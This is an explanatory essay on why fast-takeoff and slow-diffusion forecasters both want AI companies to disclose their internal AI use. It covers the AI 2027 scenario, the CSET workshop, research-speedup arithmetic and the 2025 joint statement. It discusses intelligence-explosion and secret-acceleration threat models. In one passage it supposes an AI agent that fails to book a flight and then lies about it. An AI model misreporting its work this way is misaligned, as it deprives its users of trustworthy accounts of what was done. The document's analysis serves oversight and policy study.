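# Why slow- and fast-takeoff analysts both want AI companies to report their internal AI use

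## April 2025: two forecasts and the evidence neither side could see

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also use it for their own work. Engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar firms use their firms' models to write code and run experiments, sometimes including models that customers cannot yet buy. This internal use matters to forecasters because some of it helps with AI R&D, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. If AI does a growing share of that work, advances in AI may begin to drive further advances.

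Analysts disagree about whether that will happen, and about how much it would change if it did. The slow-diffusion view is that AI, like electricity, will have its effects only as fast as firms and institutions adopt it into everyday use. The fast-takeoff view is that AI progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and that slow institutions will not hold it back for long. People on both sides nevertheless want AI companies to disclose how they use AI internally, and some of them signed a joint statement in November 2025. The dispute took its present shape in April 2025, when each side published a long essay.

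### From coding AI to superintelligence

The fast-takeoff essay, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on April 3. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in steps of a month or a few months. Its causal argument begins with OpenBrain training its models to be especially good at programming, partly because a computer can check code automatically and so give the model plenty of feedback. The company then uses the models for AI R&D, which speeds up the research. The next model arrives sooner and is a better researcher than the last.

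Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Such a loop might produce an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability. In the scenario, it takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

AI R&D automation covers any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, from help with a few lines of code to AI running the whole process. The research speedup is how many times faster AI R&D goes with AI assistance than without it. At a speedup of 2, a company does in six months what would otherwise have taken a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues' numbers refer to algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than bigger computers.

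| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Research speedup | What people outside know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain withholds it; about 250 staff and officials know its full abilities, as do Chinese spies |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | OpenBrain withholds it; in July the public gets a cheaper, weaker version |
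| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | The public first hears of it in October, through a leak |

These speedups already allow for bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because programming is just one part of research and adding more programming labor brings diminishing returns. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. Quadrupling only the algorithmic half gives a simple average of (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, and AI 2027 puts the overall speedup at "roughly 2x". By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast.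 Research still goes only 50 times faster, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

The authors call the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess", and the later numbers rest on longer chains of guesses. The 2027 date was also less certain than the title suggests. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that 2027 was near Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when drafting began. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved somewhat later by publication, though the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

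### From invention to slow social change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the slow-diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on April 15, 2025. It came out close to the other forecast by coincidence. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does to society, and that past technologies are a decent guide to how long this takes. They do not mean minor, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

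Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a new technology into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion happens when its use spreads through the economy and organizations restructure around it. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they added that users change their habits predictably, but that nobody can count on "sclerotic institutions" to reform. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious.

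In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew evidence from fields where mistakes can cause serious harm. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of road experience because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Surveys also showed light use of generative AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

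The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, quoted these passages at length that summer and disputed them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. Many doctors were already typing their cases into ChatGPT instead of waiting for hospitals to buy an approved sepsis tool.

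Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the slow-diffusion argument was "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it. They also doubted that such a speedup would happen. AI researchers have a history of crowding around fashionable ideas, and the field neglected neural networks for decades. A study of citations across 241 subjects also found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. More research output might therefore produce less progress than expected. They noted that AI development "already relies heavily on AI" and expected the role of automation to keep growing gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives.

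### Where the arguments part

The two sides disagree very little over the word "gradual". The AI Futures Project accepts that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, as Mount Everest's is.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much automation would speed up AI and how quickly the result would reach the rest of the world. Fast-takeoff analysts expect an enormous speedup that soon has effects everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the speedup, but their case doesn't depend on that doubt, so the two sides often argued about different things. The AI Futures Project called self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and was puzzled to find it "something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They answered that they hardly discussed it because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the technology. An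 AI system that redesigns itself still has to wait for a regulator's approval or for a hospital to change its routines.

The fast-takeoff authors reply that worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside an AI company, where the staff are expert users, regulation is light, and little stops them from using a new model as soon as it works. This seems right about AI companies' own use, since sepsis tools and self-driving cars are weak evidence of how fast a software company can adopt its own software. The authors also claim that once companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape", but they offer much less support for this. They grant that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories, though they think those barriers are surmountable.

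Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged, in a footnote to the guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In a 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. So even on the slow-diffusion view, what happens inside AI companies has some bearing on whether the view is true.

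### What outsiders could see

In April 2025 people outside the AI companies had few ways to find out how capable the companies' internal models were. The most capable model at any moment is often one that its developer has not released. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release, partly because of safety testing. To estimate how far Chinese developers trailed American ones, they compared DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's o1, released the month before. Like anyone outside OpenAI, they had to guess at the true gap. They judged it to be wider than a month, reasoning that OpenAI had "likely" been working on o1 for many months and must have had something comparable earlier.

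They expected the problem to get worse. If companies concentrate on AI R&D, their models will improve most in that area, where ordinary customers are unlikely to notice. A footnote in the scenario describes "a gap between the company's internal and public capabilities" that opens in 2026 and leaves the public's picture of the frontier increasingly out of date. OpenBrain's promise to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment does not close the gap, because the company defined deployment as release to outsiders. The institute therefore learns nothing about the models that the company keeps for itself. The scenario is fiction, but real practice had a similar gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment from the same month, observed that several companies already published model or system cards, which describe a model and its testing, for external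 releases, and proposed that they prepare such cards for internal deployments too.

Companies did release some figures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code, but that does not show how much AI sped up research. A laboratory could hand all its programming to AI and gain little if its researchers spent their days waiting for experiments to finish, which is the bottleneck that holds Agent-4 back in the scenario. Outside studies of programmers did not help much either. When one study reported that AI made programmers slower, the AI Futures Project called this "hilarious if true" and argued that it supported its own view, because if a tool with negative value spreads this fast, a useful one will spread faster.

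The two sides disagreed even about uses of AI that outsiders could observe. The AI Futures Project cited a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that each side seemed to grow more certain of its own reading as more evidence came in.

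Government statistics on jobs and productivity are a poor test of the two forecasts in the early years, because both allow for little change in them. The slow-diffusion view predicts this outright. In *AI 2027*, unemployment has risen by only 1% over the twelve months to October 2027, even though OpenBrain is doing a year's worth of algorithmic research every week. AI by then does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and the scenario's economists are still arguing about its effects. An unremarkable employment report is therefore not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion in progress.

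Productivity data had little to add in 2025. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues judged the technology's future effect on productivity uncertain. Some inventions, such as the light bulb, raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them. Others raise it for longer, and the economists called generative AI's influence on innovation "a crucial open question". Much of the evidence needed to answer it was inside the AI companies. The newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly argued in February 2026 that automated research could speed up AI dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing, and that pundits would then declare that the promised automation had come to nothing.

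### What each side said about transparency

The same month as the essays, Narayanan discussed the subject with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Cotra worried that companies might apply AI "almost exclusively" to further R&D, so that the effects on everyone else would arrive late and all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed AI must learn much of what it needs from use in real organizations. He predicted gradual effects on the rest of the world "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

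Cotra then asked Narayanan to imagine that he could see everything inside the companies, including their trials of how much AI raises the productivity of engineers and sales staff, their logs, and their staff surveys. In her example, this evidence showed AI systems working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said that this would "substantially change my views". That seems a larger concession than his prediction allows, perhaps because Cotra was describing an organization that had handed real authority to AI, which concerns adoption as much as research. He added that he would "strongly support" such transparency, and called it a much weaker restriction on companies than limiting open models. Cotra doubted that they would get it.

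The essay with Kapoor had, in more general terms, called reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". The guide also called for better "measurement of the present" and complained that the two sides disagreed even about things that people can observe. The AI Futures Project listed transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting among the policies both sides supported, and described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". By September 2025 the two groups were drafting a joint statement, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organizing the work.

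## July 2025: a workshop on automated AI research and why data may not settle the dispute

The joint statement grew out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits met in private for a day and a half to discuss how far companies might automate AI R&D and what signs would show it. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026.

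Both sides of the April dispute took part. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended and helped write the report. Sayash Kapoor attended but did not help write it, although two of its diagrams adapt his own. Nicholas Carlini also attended. The report's other co-authors included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft.

Two accounts of the meeting differ on how much the participants agreed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. But in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host said that participants had tried and failed to agree on what automated AI R&D would do. Both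 accounts can be right, since people can expect much the same from the next few years and still disagree wildly about where automation leads.

Workshop participants largely agreed that AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. The models helped most with engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and less with scientific work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue and interpreting surprising results. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Like Nadella's figure for code written by AI, these anecdotes show that internal use was real but don't measure how much it sped up research.

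Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for now, though they differed widely on how likely it was. Toner and colleagues warned of "major strategic surprise" because AI R&D might accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

### Four models of automated research

People at the workshop often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues described four of these ideas.

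In the productivity-multiplier model with an explosion, AI begins by doing a small share of the research and makes the whole process perhaps 20% more productive. As AI improves, it takes on more of the work, and productivity rises to 10 times its original level, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is soon moving so fast that AI learns to do them too. People do and understand less and less of the research.

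The same model can also end in a fizzle. AI again takes over a growing share of the research, but improvements become so hard to find that the extra work cannot keep progress compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.

In the Amdahl's law model, named after a rule in computer science, AI automates some work, such as writing code and running experiments, but not other work, such as devising a new research program or operating a data center. The work that AI cannot do limits the pace of everything else, so progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved.

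In the expanding pie model, people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. For instance, a laboratory whose AI runs a thousand experiments a week might need people to decide which results to trust. Progress may be very fast in this model, but people remain central to it.

The diagrams the report adapted from Kapoor illustrate Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, the natural models for someone who doubts that automation will speed up further automation. Fast-takeoff analysts expect something like the explosion, but they also consider bottlenecks, which the speedups in *AI 2027* already allow for.

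### The limit on partial automation

Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours and that AI can do 80 of those hours' work ten times as fast. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project now takes 28 hours. It goes 100/28, or about 3.6, times as fast. Amdahl's law puts this in general form:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. If AI did its share 100 times as fast, the overall speedup would rise only to 4.8. It can never pass 5, because even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain.

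The overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), so once s is high, raising p matters much more than raising s. For research to go ten times as fast, AI has to accelerate at least 90% of the work. A hundredfold speedup requires at least 99%, and a thousandfold speedup at least 99.9%. The explosion model therefore assumes that AI will take over practically all of the work, including the hardest parts.

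Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained how a company might approach such a ceiling in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do 95% of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. That factor of 20 is the ceiling Amdahl's formula gives for 95%. The company reaches it only if the extra people speed up the remaining tasks, and they couldn't shorten a two-month training run, for example.

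The formula also assumes that the list of tasks and p are fixed. Someone who expects an explosion will object that faster research raises p. In the expanding pie model, by contrast, the list grows to include new work for people. If the hours that need a person grew from 20 to 30 in the example, the ceiling would fall from 5 to about 3.3. So the formula gives the ceiling for a given degree of automation, but it can't be used to predict how far automation will go.

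### Explosion or fizzle

If AI did all the research, human tasks would no longer slow it down. Progress would then depend on whether the AI workforce grew faster than the research got harder. Eth and Davidson examined this for software alone, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and everything else except hardware. They assumed that computing power, or compute, stayed fixed, with no additional or better chips.

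They began with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

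The general version has a single parameter, r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each software doubling requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The AI workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. The table shows the resulting times if the first doubling takes a month.

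| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | 1.35 times | the same | 0.89 times |
| Time for the first two doublings | 2.3 months | 2 months | 1.9 months |
| Time for the first five doublings | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4 months |

Above r = 1, progress keeps accelerating. At r = 1.2, the arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings in about nine months, so the model must break down at some point, for example when software approaches physical limits. Progress slows when r is below 1, but it can still be fast. At r = 0.7, software goes through five doublings in less than a year, which makes it 32 times better. Eth and Davidson very roughly compared this improvement with the yearly gains of leading AI systems in 2025, which also benefited from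 more hardware.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that AI can already do all the research, that r stays constant, and that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. In practice, AI researchers would sometimes duplicate each other's work. The calculation also ignores the months it can take to train a new model. Eth and Davidson thought training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because more efficient software can also shorten training.

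Nobody knows whether r is above 1. The best estimate available to Eth and Davidson came from the research group Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. To allow for the fixed hardware, they lowered their own best guess to roughly 0.5 to 2, and called an explosion "at least decently likely".

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI were more skeptical of such estimates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they produced new ones for three areas of AI and found that the ranges again fell on both sides of 1. They also doubted the data, because counting papers about language, for example, leaves out research in other areas that language models rely on, such as the computer vision work that inspired an important design feature.

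Compute was a more serious problem. Ho and Whitfill guessed from how AI companies divide their spending that compute contributes about two thirds of the research input and labor one third. If compute is fixed, only labor can grow, so the effective r is a third of the original estimate. That put all their central estimates below 1. For example, an r of 1.2 would become 0.4, and each doubling would take about 2.8 times as long as the last.

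Eth and Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Ho and Whitfill's division by three seems to leave these effects out, so it is probably too large a reduction if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggested testing this, such as by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also noted that very few organizations could afford to test whether an improvement works at the largest scale.

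### Why more data may not settle it

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to use evidence to determine in advance whether AI will progress rapidly to superintelligence or plateau earlier. Each side has assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary.

In 2025, for example, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, since people find the task easy. Someone who expects fast progress could blame the software that connects the models to the computer, and predict that performance will quickly catch up with the models' underlying ability once that software improves.

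The two sides can also disagree about what it means when AI does well. Fast-takeoff analysts can point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and argue that automating these will speed up the automation of the rest. Slow-takeoff analysts can answer that AI has taken over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them means only "rapid progress towards hitting the next wall". If nobody has hit a wall yet, there may be no wall, or it may be further ahead.

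Both replies are reasonable, and each implies a prediction. If poor tools are the problem, models should get abruptly better at using computers when the tools improve. If AI has been automating the easy tasks first, automation should slow when those run out. But neither prediction has a date, so its supporters can keep waiting instead of conceding that it was wrong.

The arithmetic above shows the same difficulty. A research speedup of 3 or 4 is compatible with all four models, because even the explosion has to pass through it. The explosion and the fizzle in the table differ by less than two weeks over the first two doublings, and researchers cannot measure software progress nearly that precisely. The difference is plain by the fifth doubling, but software is already 32 times better by then.

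CSET's conclusion may be a little too pessimistic. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and what evidence would change their forecasts. The groups were 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both additional compute and better algorithms.

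The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this observation would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely by raising the superforecasters' estimate. High scores on a well-known test of day-long research tasks would have little effect, since many respondents already expected them.

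The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close this gap.

The sample of eighteen people was small, and METR called the results only suggestive. The respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and they may find a reason to discount the evidence when it arrives, as CSET describes. Still, the survey suggests that good evidence about long, difficult research projects could settle a fair amount of the dispute about research speed.

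Evidence of automation may be easier to get than evidence of acceleration. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank whose fellow Saif Khan had helped organize the workshop, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but left open how much faster AI capabilities would then improve. More had become known about p in the two formulas than about r.

### From AI research to other fields

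Participants also disagreed about what automated AI R&D would mean outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to do all AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought that each new field would require expensive efforts to collect data and adapt the system. AI companies have excellent data on their own research but much less on, say, agriculture. OpenAI, for example, had engineers working directly with farmers in Iowa for a project with the equipment maker John Deere.

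Steve Newman, another organizer of the workshop, summed up this dispute in the subtitle of Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*: "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If building it requires long experience of the outside world, a company cannot build it by automating its own laboratory.

Toner and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two questions. One is how well a system learns a new task from limited data, known as sample efficiency. The fewer examples a system needs, the faster it could move from AI research into fields such as chemistry or logistics, because people would have less data to collect first.

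The other question is how much a field depends on serial experiments, where researchers need the result of one before they can design the next. More intelligence may help them choose better experiments, but it does not make a slow experiment finish sooner. Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment, gave an example on The Cognitive Revolution. A drug may cause harm within seconds or only after years, and the harm may depend on the dose and the species. Researchers can discover many such effects only by giving the drug to a living animal and watching. Mahajan added that tens of thousands of doctoral students already produce good ideas, most of which nobody can afford to test. A data center full of AI scientists would produce more such ideas.

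Drug research is especially slow, and Mahajan does expect AI to transform biology eventually. In other fields, simulation can replace much of the trial and error, as it already does in many robotics tasks. Automated laboratories may also speed up experiments in fields such as materials science. How far these methods will spread is uncertain.

If AI systems can learn new fields from little data and avoid slow experiments, automated AI R&D might soon affect almost everything. Otherwise, large effects outside the companies will lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond. Toner and colleagues proposed measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI R&D becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation works in practice. This evidence might persuade people who would not be persuaded by faster AI progress alone. METR's respondents had to imagine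 that AI was improving very quickly, but they were not told how easily it could learn other kinds of work.

### What to measure

Participants ranked a long list of possible indicators, and Toner and colleagues published 14 of them in three groups. A leading indicator changes before automation has its effects, and a trailing one changes afterwards. In the table, E marks the indicators they thought were especially easy to collect at the time, and V marks those they thought were especially valuable.

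| Family | Timing | Indicators | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities | May lead | Completing tasks that take people a long time (E, V); handling messy tasks (V); learning new facts, skills and ideas on the fly (V) | Hard to define; no direct measure of AI R&D automation |
| Benchmarks of AI R&D skills | May lead | Software and hardware engineering (E); conducting experiments (E); proposing ideas; strategy and leadership | Unlikely to reflect real work fully; hard to design for the higher skills |
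| Signs inside AI companies | May trail | R&D spending; R&D employment; size and sophistication of tasks delegated to AI (V); kinds of tasks in AI R&D; gap between internal and released models (E); measured pace of AI R&D progress (E, V); researchers' impressions (E, V) | Hard to collect consistently; may reveal trade secrets |

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, can give early warning because a model can do a task before a company relies on it to do so. They work least well for the skills where early warning would be most useful. The four skills in the benchmark family range from engineering up to strategy, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the highest two. A realistic test of research strategy would need a real lab's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these secret, and if they published them, the material might end up in the training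 data of the models being tested.

There may therefore be little evidence about the top rungs until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggested tracking how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next as a partial remedy. This helps only if the rungs are roughly comparable in difficulty, and someone who thinks AI has been doing the easy tasks would deny that they are.

Signs from inside the companies come later but concern actual research. If managers give more compute to experiments that AI designed, they presumably trust its judgment. Replacing junior engineers with research scientists would suggest that a company expects to automate engineering soon. Staffing changes could come especially late, though, because in a fast takeoff AI might take over the staff's work before hiring patterns changed.

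Some of these signs could also help distinguish between the four models. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that is evidence for the expanding pie model. Regular measurements of algorithmic progress would show whether research is getting faster as well as more automated, which distinguishes an explosion from a fizzle. Other signs are ambiguous by themselves. A growing gap between internal and released models could mean that a company is keeping an advantage for its own research, or that safety testing is taking longer.

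Participants still agreed that the indicators were well worth collecting, because outsiders had only what companies chose to publish. Toner and colleagues noted that companies often have little reason to gather such information and may select what they release to attract investors. Someone who doubts that indicators can forecast an explosion may still want to know how much of the research AI does today. Better data could also reveal an acceleration already under way inside a company, which people might otherwise discover only when the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

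Three of the 14 indicators were marked both easy to collect and especially valuable. Outsiders with access to a model can measure one of them, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The other two, the pace of research progress and researchers' impressions, depend largely on what companies and their staff are willing to share. Participants generally favored more transparency but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory and whether the information should go to the public or only to governments.

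## November 2025: what the two sides signed

Asterisk magazine published the joint statement on November 12, 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who represented the slow-diffusion view, wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who represented the fast-takeoff view. All five took a position on both transparency questions that had divided the July workshop. They wanted a legal or similar requirement for companies to disclose their safety measures, and they wanted information about AI development to reach the public.

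### How they wrote it

Kapoor had already debated Kokotajlo and Lifland in public, and Narayanan had debated Kokotajlo. Written exchanges went less well. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* point by point, because they thought it mostly talked past them and a reply would do the same. For instance, the fast-takeoff authors kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and Narayanan and Kapoor kept answering that such scenarios made sense only within the fast-takeoff view. They preferred moderated conversations, where people could ask stupid questions and edit the result before publishing it.

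They also doubted that anyone could find a middle ground between the two forecasts. Each is based on a different account of how technology changes society, so a mixture may well be inconsistent. They thought it more useful to agree on policies than on beliefs, though they expected even the easy policies to be "a huge challenge in practice".

The statement, which calls on AI companies to disclose more, grew out of the workshop, where participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and failed to find them. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the first draft based on conversations with the other participants at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The five named authors, who do not include Carlini, then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

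### The eleven points

The first five points are forecasts and the other six concern policy. Several use the term "strong AGI", which here means AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans do, but faster and cheaper. Alignment means training AI systems to behave as people intend.

| | Both sides agree that | They still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether it will stop being normal somewhat earlier |
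| 2 | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it in a laboratory |
| 3 | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4 | AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | How long the failures will last |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
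| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, so safety should not depend on it alone | Whether other controls can work on superhuman AI |
| 7 | AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems | Whether that might become acceptable later |
| 8 | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | – |
| 9 | Governments must become able to follow developments in AI | – |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | – |
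| 11 | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion |

Under points 1 and 2, AI is normal before strong AGI and abnormal afterwards. Both sides could sign these points because they leave open whether anyone will build strong AGI soon. The fast-takeoff authors think it is more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it will require long feedback from the outside world, which would limit the pace. They accept that if it did arrive within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

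Point 1 also forecasts that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so total progress will accelerate, "but not dramatically so". This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law. It is slightly surprising that the *AI 2027* side signed it, because *AI 2027* has algorithmic research already going four times faster in March 2027, while people still do much of the thinking. A footnote gives them some room. They expect AI to become less normal as it approaches strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to get from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at practically all. The statement doesn't define a dramatic acceleration, so the two sides could agree on the sentence and still disagree about whether a fourfold speedup is dramatic.

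The two sides could agree on point 4, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, partly because the fast-takeoff authors had moved their forecasts later. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November, the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Kokotajlo could hardly have signed point 4 with his April median, and even in November the three agreed "only barely". Point 4 also allows for a substantial chance that AGI arrives earlier. In the interview that AXRP published in August 2026, Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

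Under points 3 and 4, AI could excel on benchmarks and still be unreliable at everyday tasks. All five authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None of them would be very surprised if, in late 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. It might get distracted by the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it, whereas a human travel agent would be more likely to make a mistake like choosing an inconvenient departure time. The fast-takeoff authors think engineers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

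If both sides expect high benchmark scores, those scores cannot do much to settle the dispute. The fast-takeoff authors do treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI R&D is to automation. One is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI, whatever its benchmark scores.

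### What companies should disclose

The authors recorded no disagreement on points 8, 9 and 10, and transparency is one of those three subjects. Under point 8 they wrote that developers of frontier AI "should be required to be transparent about the safety measures put in place". This is the only requirement in the point. The other items are recommendations:

- Independent auditors should evaluate AI systems regularly during training and again at the end.
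- Developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe to use.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Independent researchers should have safe harbors, which let them test a company's models for safety without fear of punishment for breaking its terms of service.

Unlike Britain's AI safety institute in *AI 2027*, auditors who examined systems during training would also see those that a company later kept for internal use. The authors don't mention this, and they don't say who would choose the auditors or what access the auditors would have.

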